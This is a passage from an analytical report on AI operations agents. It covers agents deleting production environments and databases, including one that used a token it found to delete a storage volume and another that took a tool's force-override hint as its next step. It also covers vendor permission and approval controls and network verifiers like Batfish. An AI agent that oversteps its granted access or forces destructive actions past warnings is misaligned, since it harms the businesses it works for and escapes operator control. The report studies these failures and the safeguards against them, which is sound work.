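Amazon's correction is also inconsistent. In one paragraph Amazon calls the cause of the incident "unrelated to AI", but in a later one it says the incident related to an engineer following inaccurate advice from an AI tool. This was the company's second correction of the Financial Times in three weeks. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Corey Quinn (2026) thought that Amazon's tone had moved from "informing" to "coping".

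Two second-hand summaries of further internal documents, by OpenClawAI and Particle News, link AI only to the smaller of the two outages. On March 2, shoppers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. The documents named Amazon Q as "one of the primary contributors". The six-hour outage on March 5 followed a configuration change that someone deployed without formal approval, and Amazon lost an estimated 6.3 million orders, about fifty times as many. The summaries are weak sources, but if they are right, the larger outage was a familiar kind of failure that could have happened without AI.

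Later commentary often omitted this distinction. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes the six-hour outage and the lost orders, then discusses "the Amazon incident" as a single failure caused by immature technology. It also says Amazon responded with a new rule that senior engineers must review AI-assisted changes. Tom's Hardware also reported such a rule, but Amazon denies introducing it.

### Whether "user error" is a rival explanation

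Amazon attributed both the Cost Explorer interruption and the retail incident to "user error". For Cost Explorer, that explanation is compatible with the claim that Kiro caused the outage, because the Financial Times's sources described the action that brought the system down and Amazon described why that action was possible. The two accounts conflict only over the words "not AI". If the sources are right about Kiro, the outage required both its attempt to delete the environment and the engineer's excess permissions. The attempt would have failed if the permissions had been as narrow as Amazon intended, and the excess permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller change.

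The accounts would conflict if the engineer decided on the deletion and Kiro only carried it out. An intermediate possibility is that Kiro proposed the deletion and the engineer approved it. Amazon says that Kiro requests approval before acting by default, but not whether it did so this time or whether the engineer had turned those requests off. A log of the session would settle this. Amazon posted a postmortem internally but has not published it.

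Amazon's better argument is that the same thing "could occur with any developer tool or manual action". An engineer with excessive permissions can delete an environment by hand, but that doesn't mean one would have done so. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, says he would not have made his agent's mistake. At PocketOS, it is hard to imagine that a person dealing with a login problem in staging would search unrelated files for a key and then use it to delete a storage volume without checking its contents.

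The PocketOS case also suggests why agents make old permission mistakes more dangerous. Giving the token excessive permissions was a human error, but it did no harm while the people who knew about the token used it only for domains. An agent trying to get past an obstacle may use whatever it can reach. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's perspective, similarly argues that a person running a command knows why they are running it, while an agent acts on an interpretation of its task that can drift.

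Across the cases, people assigned blame in very different ways to rather similar combinations of causes.

| Case | What the agent did | What people had done | Who blames whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Proposed and ran the destroy command | Shared one setup between two sites, switched off permission requests, let the command run | The founder blames himself |
| PocketOS | Used a token it had found to delete a volume | Stored an account-wide token; built an interface that deleted at once | The founder blames Cursor and Railway; critics blame PocketOS |
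| AWS Cost Explorer | Reportedly deleted and recreated the environment | Gave an engineer broader permissions than intended | The newspaper's sources blame Kiro and the lack of oversight; Amazon blames user error |
| Amazon's store | Gave wrong advice based on an old wiki | Left the wiki outdated and followed the advice | Amazon blames user error |

A blameless postmortem of the kind Crume and colleagues recommend can list both user error and agent error. An organisation that records only "user error" will probably tighten its permissions, which is useful, but it may learn nothing about which tasks its agents handle badly. Amazon tightened its permissions and also made peer review mandatory for access to production. If an organisation records only "agent error", it may wait for a better model and leave the token where it is.

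### Reports from the second half of 2026

Such losses have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported on July 30 that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. The Russian headline quotes the agent as writing, "The database has been destroyed. I am to blame." Backups restored only part of the data, whereas the hosting companies for DataTalks.Club and PocketOS eventually recovered all the data lost in those incidents.

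Prisma, which makes database tools, describes what may be the same incident. A developer asked for a change to one field, and the agent dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed to the production database and the tool did not check. Prisma puts much of the blame on the design of such tools. When its older software refused to run a risky command unattended, the error message included the option that would force the command through. An agent trying to finish its task can treat that message as the next step, where a person might see a warning. Prisma has newer products to promote, but its explanation is specific, and other toolmakers could look for the same flaw in their own error messages.

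Other reports from these months are less closely related to operations or less certain. In September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered an allegation that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season of television. Both outlets hedge in their headlines. Neither case clearly involved keeping an online service running, although the agents had the same power to delete data.

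### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

New cases appear every few weeks, but counting entries in public incident databases may not show how many there are or whether they are increasing from year to year. The AI Incident Database collects reports about harm connected with AI, and its editors group reports about the same event into a numbered incident. A new incident must have been the subject of a report published elsewhere. Later cases with the same causes, harms and system can be listed under the first one as "variants", which do not need outside coverage. One entry may therefore cover several events, and an event that nobody writes about will usually have no entry.

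*Incident 1442* (2026), the AI Incident Database's entry for Kiro, shows how much interpretation goes into a record. It links five reports, but at least three are news articles based on the Financial Times's story and a fourth is Amazon's rebuttal, so they are far from five independent confirmations. The date, December 15, is an editor's estimate. Software classified the case and named AI as the main cause, which Amazon disputes, though the written description gives both sides. The entry also lists Cost Explorer among the AI systems implicated, but Cost Explorer was the service that went down.

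The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects cases from news sources and uses AI to describe them. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data within days. The entry also classifies PocketOS, which serves car rental firms, under real estate. Collections built from news coverage will tend to miss recoveries, because the loss of a database attracts more articles than its recovery.

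Companies also collect incidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker's involvement. Cyera sells products for securing data and AI, so it benefits from a long list, but the count would be hard to interpret even if it came from a source with no stake in it.

Suppose agents make $N$ changes to live systems in a year and $H$ of them do harm. The rate that an operator wants to know is

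$$r = \frac{H}{N}.$$

A database contains only the harmful changes that somebody reported and an editor accepted. If these are a share $q$ of the total, the number of recorded cases is

$$K = qH = q\,r\,N.$$

The databases provide $K$ but not the other two numbers that $r$ depends on. If Cyera's list were complete and agents had made a million changes, 188 cases would mean about 1.9 harmful changes in every 10,000. If agents had made a billion changes, the rate would be about 1.9 in every 10 million. If only a tenth of the cases had become public, both rates would be ten times higher. A rising count is equally ambiguous, because $K$ grows when agents get worse, when companies use them more, or when journalists take more interest.

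The share $q$ also probably differs between kinds of company. The founders of DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, both small companies, chose to publish their incidents. Grigorev writes a newsletter about his work, and Crane wanted the case to get attention. The two AWS cases became public only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Large companies probably have other incidents that stay internal, and small ones surely have some that would not interest outsiders.

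The choice of what to count in $N$ also matters. Agents such as Amazon's triage agent mostly read data, and counting those reads would make almost any agent look safe. A fair comparison with engineers would count changes of similar difficulty and risk, and weight each failure by its damage. Otherwise an agent that makes thousands of trivial edits would look better than an engineer who handles dangerous changes.

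A few companies could compare how often agents and people cause these failures. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It presumably has records of which changes an agent made, but it has not published a comparison, so its statement may mean that it looked and found no difference, or that it did not look. The public cases show that agents with broad access can delete live systems and how this happens, but not whether agents do so more or less often than people.

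### The outages of November 2026

A run of outages in one week of November 2026 started a national argument in the United States about what had caused them. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) lists most of them. On Thursday, November 12, Microsoft's Exchange Online, an email service with 450 million users, failed for nearly a day. On Friday, a router fault in El Dorado, Arkansas, disrupted radar data and aircraft communications at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. On Monday, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble reaching their bank accounts, and United Airlines lost several pilot applications for about 30 minutes. On Tuesday, a classified network at the National Security Agency went down.

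None of the organisations named an agent's action or AI-written code as a cause of the outages, although many people online blamed AI agents. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, also suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. Microsoft cited heavier traffic, reduced server capacity and two software bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months. The FAA said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Chase blamed an internal software bug, and United said only that it had a technology problem. The National Security Agency did not specify a cause.

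Officials described an indirect role for AI. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, ruled out cyberattacks and said that companies were patching vulnerabilities on a "much larger scale" than before. AI models have found thousands of software flaws in recent months, so administrators must install more fixes with less time to test each one. On this account, people made the mistakes while rushing to fix flaws that AI had found.

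The explanation is plausible, but the companies' statements give it little support. Walker writes that most of the outages had been attributed to patching, but the FAA, Chase and Microsoft did not mention patching when they explained the causes. One of Microsoft's bugs did appear only the day before the outage, which would be consistent with a recent patch. Clayton may also have had information that the companies did not publish.

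Some experts rejected any connection with AI. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, told Walker that these were cascading failures of a decades-old kind, with "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". In a cascading failure, one part breaks, its load moves to other parts, and they fail in turn. Microsoft's outage fits this description well, since its servers became overwhelmed as they tried to recover. But a failure can spread this way whether a person or an AI wrote the bug that started it. There is no public evidence that AI-written code was at fault at Chase or Microsoft, though outsiders cannot rule it out.

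It is also unclear whether the week was as unusual as it seemed. Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to November 16, the most in any week for a year. But the 30 days to mid-November included only three major outages, compared with a typical five. The number of reports depends mainly on how many people a failure affects and how long it lasts, so a single day-long email outage affecting hundreds of millions of users can set a record.

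## Permissions, approvals and limits in vendors' products

An agent can delete a live database only if it has a credential that allows the deletion, as the agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS did. Companies that sell operations agents therefore provide controls on what an agent can reach, what it can do there and who must approve its actions first. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and AWS's DevOps Agent are useful to compare because both can now change a customer's cloud systems. AWS added this ability on August 25, 2026, and has since renamed the product AWS Ops Agent.

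### What enforces a limit

When an agent sends a deletion request to a cloud platform, the platform checks the account's permissions and rejects the request if they do not include deletion. This check does not depend on the model's reasoning, whereas an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it.

Vendors use the word "guardrail" both for limits enforced outside the model and for written instructions to it. DuploCloud, which sells cloud automation, puts security policies and restrictions on environments into its agent's system prompt. The company says these instructions are not "model-dependent inference that could vary between runs". The wording is the same in every run, but the model may not always follow it, and PocketOS's agent broke written rules of this kind.

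Some products add a filter that reads each request and blocks any that seem dangerous. An engineer writing for DZone tested one, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, on 100 prompts that ranged from routine reads to destructive commands and attempts to trick the model. When the engineer tuned the filter to catch every dangerous action, it had a false positive rate of 40%, blocking harmless requests such as listing resources or adding capacity in staging. A permission check avoids this trade-off because it depends on the operation, not the request's wording.

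### Separate identities and read-only access

An agent with its own account has only the rights assigned to that account. In the Cost Explorer case, by contrast, Kiro reportedly had its operator's rights.

Azure SRE Agent has a managed identity, which is an account that Azure maintains for a piece of software. If the agent needs a right that this identity lacks, it asks an administrator to authorise the operation with the administrator's own credentials. According to Microsoft, the agent does not keep the administrator's rights afterwards. The identity's limits also apply when the agent works unattended, so a read-only identity stops it from making a change even if its settings allow it to act alone.

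AWS customers create roles, which are sets of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. The agent investigates under one role and needs another to make changes. According to AWS's *What's new*, reading is available by default, but actions that create or modify resources are disabled. To enable these actions, a customer has to register the second role and then switch the feature on.

AWS used to present the agent's lack of write access as a safeguard. In December 2025, it advised customers to grant the agent only read permissions. In June 2026, the first protection against prompt injection listed in its security documentation was that the agent's tools could not change resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. Customers who now enable changes give up that protection and depend more on the approval step. AWS also made customers responsible for ensuring that the agent's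 data sources are trustworthy, which is hard to do for logs that contain text from outsiders.

Read access needs limits too, because the agent at PocketOS found the token it used by reading a file. Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) explains that AWS keeps a list of extra permissions that customers can give its DevOps Agent for investigations. On August 5, AWS added everything in its general read-only policy to the list, along with permission to decrypt data. DevOps Agent can also write and run its own code in an isolated sandbox, where it can only read AWS resources and the customer decides which outside addresses it can contact.

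### Permitted actions and approval at AWS

AWS offers customers a ready-made set of permissions for the role that makes changes. This policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every action on every resource except in nine services that manage accounts, identities and credentials, where it allows only a few reads. A customer who accepted the role without reading it would be doing what Kashif Nazir, an architect at Cloudhouse, warned about in LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026): "agents being handed permissions no one properly thought through".

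However, the agent never has all of these permissions at once. After an operator approves an operation, AWS issues temporary credentials with a second policy that covers only that operation and the resource it affects. The agent can do only what both policies allow. AWS builds the second policy from its own list of supported actions, so the agent cannot take an action missing from that list, even if the role allows it.

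In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested this on two demonstration faults. In the first, Takayama deleted a firewall rule so that an application could not reach its database. The agent's mitigation plan included adding a rule, but AWS blocked that step because it was not a supported action. In the second, the application had lost its connection because of a missing route. The agent requested approval to create the route, Takayama clicked "Approve", and the application recovered. In the first case, the short list of supported actions blocked a repair that was probably right, which an engineer would then have to make by hand.

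Some operations remain forbidden even if the role allows them and the operator approves. The agent will not delete resources such as servers, storage buckets or database tables, or change permissions boundaries. It also will not pass a role to another service, because that could indirectly widen its own access. AWS describes these as guardrails that the agent enforces on its own operations, which leaves unclear how much of the enforcement is done by software separate from the model.

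AWS records each approval in an *ApprovalAction*, which has fields for the request, the paused tool call and the decision ("approved" or "rejected"), but none for the approver's reasons or the evidence the approver looked at. Another field can hold the text of the button the person clicked. AWS's examples are "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject", but AWS does not explain there what a broader approval covers. If it covers more than one operation, approvals can be less specific than AWS's general description suggests.

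### Run modes at Microsoft

Azure SRE Agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool if its identity has the necessary rights. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode, it acts and then reports what it did.

A new agent starts in Review mode, but this setting applies only to jobs that have no mode of their own. Response plans, which customers write to tell the agent how to handle a type of incident, default to Autonomous, as do scheduled tasks. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so a team that writes a response plan for production must change the default to follow that recommendation.

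In Review mode, only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve an action. Standard users can request one, but Azure's servers reject their attempts to approve it, even if the button appears on their screen. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* presents this as a division of labour between an engineer who asks and a manager who approves. However, an administrator can do both, and whoever creates an agent automatically becomes an administrator.

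The author role may leave a larger gap. Authors cannot approve individual actions, but they write response plans, which include the mode, so they may be able to authorise a whole class of future actions. When standard users create scheduled tasks through Azure's programming interface, Microsoft blocks any mode above the agent's general setting. *Run Modes* mentions no such restriction for response plans.

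The approval step also covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data without approval unless the customer adds rules for individual tools. These actions rarely cause an outage, but an email can reveal confidential data or spread a false diagnosis.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the patterns the team consistently approves. This is reasonable for frequent actions that do little harm when wrong. For other actions, a month of approvals is weak evidence, because a restart may be harmless on most days but damaging during a database migration. Rogers made a similar mistake when it lowered its risk rating before its outage.

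### Quotas and audit logs

AWS also sets monthly quotas for investigation hours and chat requests, according to its *DevOps Agent IAM permissions*. These quotas contain costs and can eventually stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. They do little to limit damage, since the deletion at PocketOS took a single request. A quota meant to prevent damage would have to limit something like the number of machines an agent changes in an hour.

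Audit logs can show what happened, but they do not prevent it. AWS's agent keeps a journal of its reasoning and actions that it cannot edit. CloudTrail, AWS's general log of requests, records which operator approved each change. Azure customers can look up what the agent did, who approved it and which identity it used. DuploCloud says it records the request, each proposed command, the approval and the outcome for every ticket. Logs can also expose secrets, so AWS warns customers not to put passwords in certain extra request fields, which CloudTrail stores exactly as sent.

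The table compares the two cloud companies' products.

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Default for changes | Review for the agent as a whole, Autonomous for response plans and scheduled tasks | Disabled |
| What can run unattended | Any Azure operation that its identity allows, in Autonomous mode | Investigations, but no changes to infrastructure |
| Who approves | An administrator of the agent | The operator |
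| If the agent lacks a right | An administrator can lend theirs for one operation | The operation fails, even after approval |
| Deleting resources | Possible if the identity allows it | Refused, even after approval |
| Record of approval | Who approved and which identity the agent used | An entry in CloudTrail that names the operator |

AWS has stricter defaults and has loosened its limits gradually. Its *Document history* shows that the agent gained more actions in other companies' services, such as GitHub and PagerDuty, on November 20. On December 2, AWS added instructions for running a mitigation plan one stage at a time, stopping it and rolling it back. For actions on infrastructure, AWS still promises that "nothing runs until you approve".

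### How the controls would have fared in earlier failures

Nobody has replayed the earlier outages and deletions against these products, but the documentation gives a fair idea of what would have happened.

Both products would have narrowed Kiro's permissions in the Cost Explorer case, because Azure's agent has its own identity and AWS's gets credentials for one approved operation at a time. Neither guarantees a second person's approval, which was reportedly also missing in that case. Takayama both requested and approved the new route, and an Azure administrator could do the same. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, which addresses the lack of a second approval more directly than either product does.

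At DataTalks.Club, the agent had all the permissions it needed to delete the platform. AWS's agent would have refused to delete the database. In Review mode, Azure's agent would have deleted it unless an administrator noticed the mistake, and Grigorev did not notice his own. In Autonomous mode, it would have deleted the database unless the customer had restricted its permissions or added a rule against the deletion.

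AWS's refusal has limits too. AWS describes it as covering operations on AWS resources, so in other companies' services customers depend more on the permissions they grant and how they classify each tool. Some changes that don't delete a resource can do as much harm. For example, a permission system could class the deletion of the filter at Rogers as an edit to a router's configuration.

Restricting the agent's own account would not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent used a token it had found. AWS's sandbox should offer some protection, since code running in it could use such a token only at addresses the customer has permitted.

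None of these limits apply when an engineer acts on an agent's wrong advice, as happened at Amazon's store. AWS's ban on deletions may lead to more cases like this. When the agent refuses to delete something, it explains how to do it manually where possible, and the operator then deletes it with their own credentials. If the advice is wrong, the permission system still allows the deletion because the operator has the right to delete.

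Checks on the system being changed work better here because they apply no matter who proposed the change. Peer review is one such check, if the reviewer can recognise the error.

### Flaws in the software around the agent

Limits outside the model depend on ordinary software, which has bugs. Two public records, both several months old, describe serious bugs in Azure SRE Agent. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-32173* (2026) covers a flaw published on April 2. One of the product's gateways did not authenticate users properly, so an outsider without an account could obtain information over the network. The flaw scored 8.6 out of 10 for severity, and according to the record, an official fix was available.

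The second flaw, published on August 7, was more severe, scoring 9.9. A missing authorisation check let someone who already had some access gain more, according to *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The entry does not specify what an attacker could do with that access, so it is unclear whether they could have bypassed the approval step.

Neither flaw required the model to make a mistake. An operations agent combines telemetry and permissions from many systems, so a flaw in the software around it can expose more than the same flaw in a small tool. Companies differ in which flaws they find and publish, so these records don't show that Azure's product is less secure than others.

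### An operational assurance contract

Vendors describe their controls one at a time, which makes it hard to see whether a given agent has enough of them. Bilal and colleagues propose an "operational assurance contract" that lists, for each level of autonomy, everything that must be in place before an agent may work at that level. In slightly changed notation, the contract for level $k$ is

$$C_k = (T_k, Q_k, G_k, U_k, B_k),$$

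where $T_k$ is the set of permitted tools, $Q_k$ the evidence the agent must collect, $G_k$ the gates, $U_k$ the duties for rollout, rollback and audit, and $B_k$ the budget. A run satisfies the contract only if its record shows that the agent met all five parts.

The table below fills in the contract for the slow checkout. In this example, the agent may restore the previous version of the payment service after approval. The numbers are illustrative.

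| Part of the contract | Slow checkout after a payment release |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Read logs, metrics, traces and release history; draft a rollback; execute a rollback of the payment service and nothing else |
| Required evidence | Traces that show payments waiting for the database; log lines that show the extra connections; proof that the delays began with the release; proof that the old version still works with the current database |
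| Gates | A policy check on the proposed rollback, an automatic test of the old version, an engineer's approval |
| Rollout, rollback and audit | Old version on 5% of traffic for ten minutes, automatic reversal if errors rise, a signed record of the change |
| Budget | 40 tool calls and 15 minutes, after which the agent hands over to the engineer |

If the agent guessed the cause from the timing of the update alone, the rollback would restore the checkout, but the run would violate the contract because the required traces and log lines would be missing. If the agent instead concluded that the database needed more capacity, it would have to hand over to the engineer because it has no tool for adding capacity.

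Microsoft's sample approval request gives high memory use as the reason an application is slow, proposes a restart and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Under the contract's evidence requirement, the administrator would also receive the evidence for the memory problem, the results of completed checks and the conditions for reversing the action.

For network changes, Bilal and colleagues suggest that a gate could also calculate a risk score,

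$$\text{Risk} = \alpha\,\text{Blast} + \beta\,\text{Novelty} + \gamma\,(1-\text{Coverage}),$$

and reject anything above a threshold. Blast estimates how much the change could affect, novelty measures how far it departs from patterns known to be safe, and coverage is how thoroughly the checks exercise the parts being changed. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a familiar change to 5% of a network might have a novelty of 0.1 and a coverage of 0.9. Its risk would be $0.025 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.075$. An unfamiliar change to the whole network, with a novelty of 0.6 and a coverage of 0.3, would score $0.5 + 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.83$.

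The score shows an operator's reasoning, but it depends on weights that someone has to choose. Using it could also lead to Rogers' mistake if a series of successful changes makes the next one look familiar. The contract as a whole is also a proposal, and its designers do not claim that anyone has implemented or tested every part of it.

### How much evidence supports the controls

Bilal and colleagues conclude that the evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose but much less complete for agents that make changes. They call this the capability–assurance gap. Of the 185 works in their evidence base, only 28 evaluated a language model on an operations task, and only three of those were primarily about safety or assurance.

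The gap also appears among the 13 operational systems they classified. Six of the eight that only read or diagnose had evidence from production. Of the five that could propose or make changes, one had evidence from an operational case and four had only controlled tests. The numbers are small, and no second person screened the works independently, but the difference fits the deployments described earlier.

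The evidence base includes nine standards and official documents. According to the survey, these can define an obligation but cannot show that meeting it works. An operator can follow such guidance in full and still not know how often its approval step stops a bad change.

The documentation for Azure SRE Agent, AWS Ops Agent and DuploCloud describes safeguards but doesn't report tests of them. The only testing has come from users, and there has been little of it. Takayama tried two faults, and the engineer writing for DZone ran 100 prompts through a general-purpose filter. A useful test would present an agent with false evidence and with harmful actions that its role permits, then count how many harmful changes got through and how many good repairs the safeguards blocked.

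AWS now offers mathematical proof in place of such tests, at least for some rules. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AWS released a preview of its Greenlight service on December 1. Customers describe the limits on an agent's behaviour, the service turns them into formal rules, and automated reasoning proves that the agent will stay within them. AWS has used this kind of reasoning on its own cloud and network infrastructure for more than a decade.

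A proof can cover cases that no test would include, but it covers only what the rules express. If a rule allows an agent to add routes to a network, a proof that the agent obeys the rule does not show that a particular route will send traffic to the right place.

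## How a network change can be checked before it is made

Whether a new route sends traffic to the right place depends on the combined settings of many routers. A verifier is a program that computes how a network would behave under a proposed configuration and checks that behaviour against specifications. Someone must first write these specifications, which state what the network is supposed to do precisely enough for a program to test. Researchers developed verifiers to catch engineers' mistakes, years before agents began to write configurations. A verifier works the same way whoever wrote the change, so it could also be used to block an agent's changes that violate the specifications.

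### Stating what the network should do

In intent-based networking, operators state the results they want and leave the device settings to software. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), which sets out the field's vocabulary for the Internet Research Task Force, defines intent as a set of goals and outcomes that does not specify how to achieve them. In one of its examples, an operator wants traffic that starts in one region to stay out of a second region unless that region is its destination. An instruction to build a tunnel from A to B over a particular path is not an intent, because it prescribes the method.

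The work then has two parts. In fulfilment, software translates the operator's statement into device settings and applies them. In assurance, software monitors the network, compares its behaviour with the intent, and either corrects a difference or alerts someone. Assurance has to continue because a network that met an intent at first may stop meeting it, for example after a later edit to one router. Clemm and colleagues call this intent drift.

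A check can work correctly and still miss an error in how software translated an operator's request. Suppose an operator asks that "the branch offices should reach the data centres". Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, point out that a sentence of this form has at least four meanings, depending on whether it covers all or only some of the offices, and all or only some of the data centres. If the operator meant all the data centres but the software interprets the request as one per office, it may produce a configuration that connects each office to only one, and a check based on the same interpretation will pass.

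Clemm and colleagues therefore want the system to refine the statement in a dialogue with the operator. A language model makes this dialogue easier to build, but it can also misread the operator, so it would be safer for the operator to confirm the specification itself rather than a summary. This is practical because a specification may be one line long even when the configuration runs to thousands.

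Assurance compares the intent with a running network, so it mostly finds a bad change after the change has begun to affect traffic. A verifier can make the comparison before the change is made.

### From configuration files to a counterexample

Batfish is an open-source verifier that began as a research project about a decade before Brown and colleagues' retrospective. A small invented network shows how it works.

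Three routers, A, B and C, are connected in a row. Office staff and the guest Wi-Fi connect to A. Behind C is a data centre with mail servers at 10.1.0.0/16 (every address that begins with 10.1), a new booking system at 10.2.0.0/16 and payroll at 10.9.0.0/16. C announces all three blocks to B, and a filter on B controls which announcements B passes on to A. The operator has two specifications:

- A reaches 10.2.0.0/16.
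- Guests never reach 10.9.0.0/16.

Clemm and colleagues would class "deny traffic to P1 unless it comes from P2" as a firewall rule, not an intent. The guest specification is close to such a rule, but it states only an outcome, which a missing route satisfies as well as a firewall does.

B's filter permits only 10.1.0.0/16, so staff cannot use the booking system. An agent diagnoses this correctly and proposes to replace the line with one that permits every block beginning with 10. The verifier runs once on the current configuration and once on the proposed one.

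Batfish parses the three configuration files into a common format that does not depend on the router's manufacturer. The line on B becomes an entry with the router, neighbour, action and address range.

Batfish then computes routes by simulating the announcements that the routers would exchange, repeating the exchange until no routing table changes. The user specifies which links are up and what outside networks announce. A learns a route only to 10.1.0.0/16 under the current filter, but learns routes to all three blocks under the proposed one.

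The order of the simulated messages can affect the result. If two neighbouring routers always send their updates at the same instant, each may keep switching to the other's route and back. Real routers would be unlikely to stay synchronised like this, so Batfish never lets neighbours send updates at the same time. If a network's routing never settles, Batfish reports it, because that can be a real fault.

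Batfish derives forwarding behaviour by building a graph of the paths through the network from the routing tables and packet filters. Each connection in the graph is labelled with the set of packets that can cross it. The label on the connection from A to B changes from "packets for 10.1.0.0/16" to "packets for any of the three blocks".

**Testing the specifications.** Let $G$ be all possible packets from guests to 10.9.0.0/16, and let $L_{AB}$ and $L_{BC}$ be the labels on the two connections. The guest packets that arrive at C are

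$$G \cap L_{AB} \cap L_{BC}.$$

The guest specification holds only if this set is empty. It is empty under the current filter, because $L_{AB}$ contains no packets for payroll. Under the proposed filter it equals $G$, so every packet in $G$ gets through. For the booking system, all packets that A sends to 10.2.0.0/16 must instead arrive.

| | Current filter | Proposed filter | Filter that adds only 10.2.0.0/16 |
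|---|---|---|---|
| A's route to 10.2.0.0/16 | None | Through B | Through B |
| A's route to 10.9.0.0/16 | None | Through B | None |
| "A reaches 10.2.0.0/16" | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| "Guests never reach 10.9.0.0/16" | Holds | Fails | Holds |

Batfish can handle all possible packets because it stores a set of packets as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits in a packet's header, instead of listing every packet. The set of packets addressed to 10.9.0.0/16 needs only 16 questions, one for each of the first 16 bits of the destination address, although it covers 65,536 addresses and every combination of the other header fields. The number of different questions barely depends on the size of the network. On 11 real networks with between 75 and 2,735 devices, Batfish needed at most six questions beyond its standard 261.

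When a specification fails, Batfish returns a counterexample, which is a packet that breaks it. Here, it might be a packet from the guest address 10.50.0.7 to the payroll address 10.9.0.1 that enters at A, passes through B and arrives at C. Batfish also gives the routing and filter entries the packet matched, and a similar packet that does not break the specification, so an engineer can compare the two.

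The agent's change is a regression, because a specification that held before the change fails after it. A reviewer could easily miss this in the diff, because the edited line is on B and mentions neither guests nor payroll, and the guests connect to a different router. Guests had been unable to reach payroll only because a route happened to be missing.

### Checking rules on arrival and checking many failures at once

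Some networks have a central controller that computes the forwarding rules and installs them on the devices. VeriFlow, a research tool from 2013, checks each rule as the controller sends it. It works out which packets the rule affects and examines only their paths, which is much quicker than analysing the whole network again. If a controller ran the example network, VeriFlow could catch the rule that sends payroll packets from A to B before the controller installed it on A.

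In the network described, however, A computes that rule itself after receiving B's announcement, so B's new filter is already in effect by the time the rule exists. Batfish predicts the rule from the configuration files, so it can reject the edit before anyone applies it. This requires an accurate model of how routers compute their rules, which VeriFlow doesn't need because it is given the rules directly.

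Batfish's simulation covers only the environment the user supplies. Suppose the engineers keep the agent's broad filter on B and block the guests with a packet filter on A's link to B. A backup link from A to C has no packet filter and carries traffic only when the main link fails. Both specifications hold while every link is up, but if the main link fails, A sends the guests' packets over the backup link and they reach payroll.

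Minesweeper, a research tool from 2017, can find this fault in one query. It describes the routers' behaviour as a logical formula in which the state of each link and the announcements from outside are unknowns. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for an environment $e$ such that

$$N(c, e) \wedge \neg P,$$

where $N(c,e)$ describes how the network behaves with configuration $c$ and $P$ is the specification. If a solution exists, it is a counterexample that includes the failure responsible, in this case the loss of the link between A and B. If none exists, the specification holds in every environment that the formula covers.

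Testing each possible failure separately soon becomes impractical. The largest network in Brown and colleagues' study has 40,126 links, so there are 40,126 possible single-link failures and about 805 million possible pairs. The alternative is to reason about the failures together, but the formulas can become too hard to solve.

### What verifiers have caught in production

In the first Batfish paper, *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, Fogel, Fung and colleagues (2015) ran the tool on two large university networks and found many violations of three properties. The networks' operators confirmed that most of these were configuration errors and fixed several within a day of hearing about them.

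The original program was too slow to run on every change. Brown and colleagues replaced most of it, and the new version computed routes and forwarding tables about 1,500 times faster on the one network where they compared the two. Their largest test used a data centre network with 8.7 million lines of configuration and nearly 16 million routes. Loading the files and running 100 reachability queries took about five minutes on a laptop.

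A retrospective on Batfish reports that many large enterprises use the tool and that Oracle's cloud runs it behind a tool for customers. In one case, an engineer changing a network's connection to its provider expected to edit two routers. After running Batfish repeatedly, the engineer found that ten needed new configurations, and said this had saved days of debugging. The retrospective does not count the errors Batfish has caught or the outages it has prevented. Batfish's developers wrote it and formerly sold products based on the tool, so it is better evidence that the method works at scale than of how much it helps.

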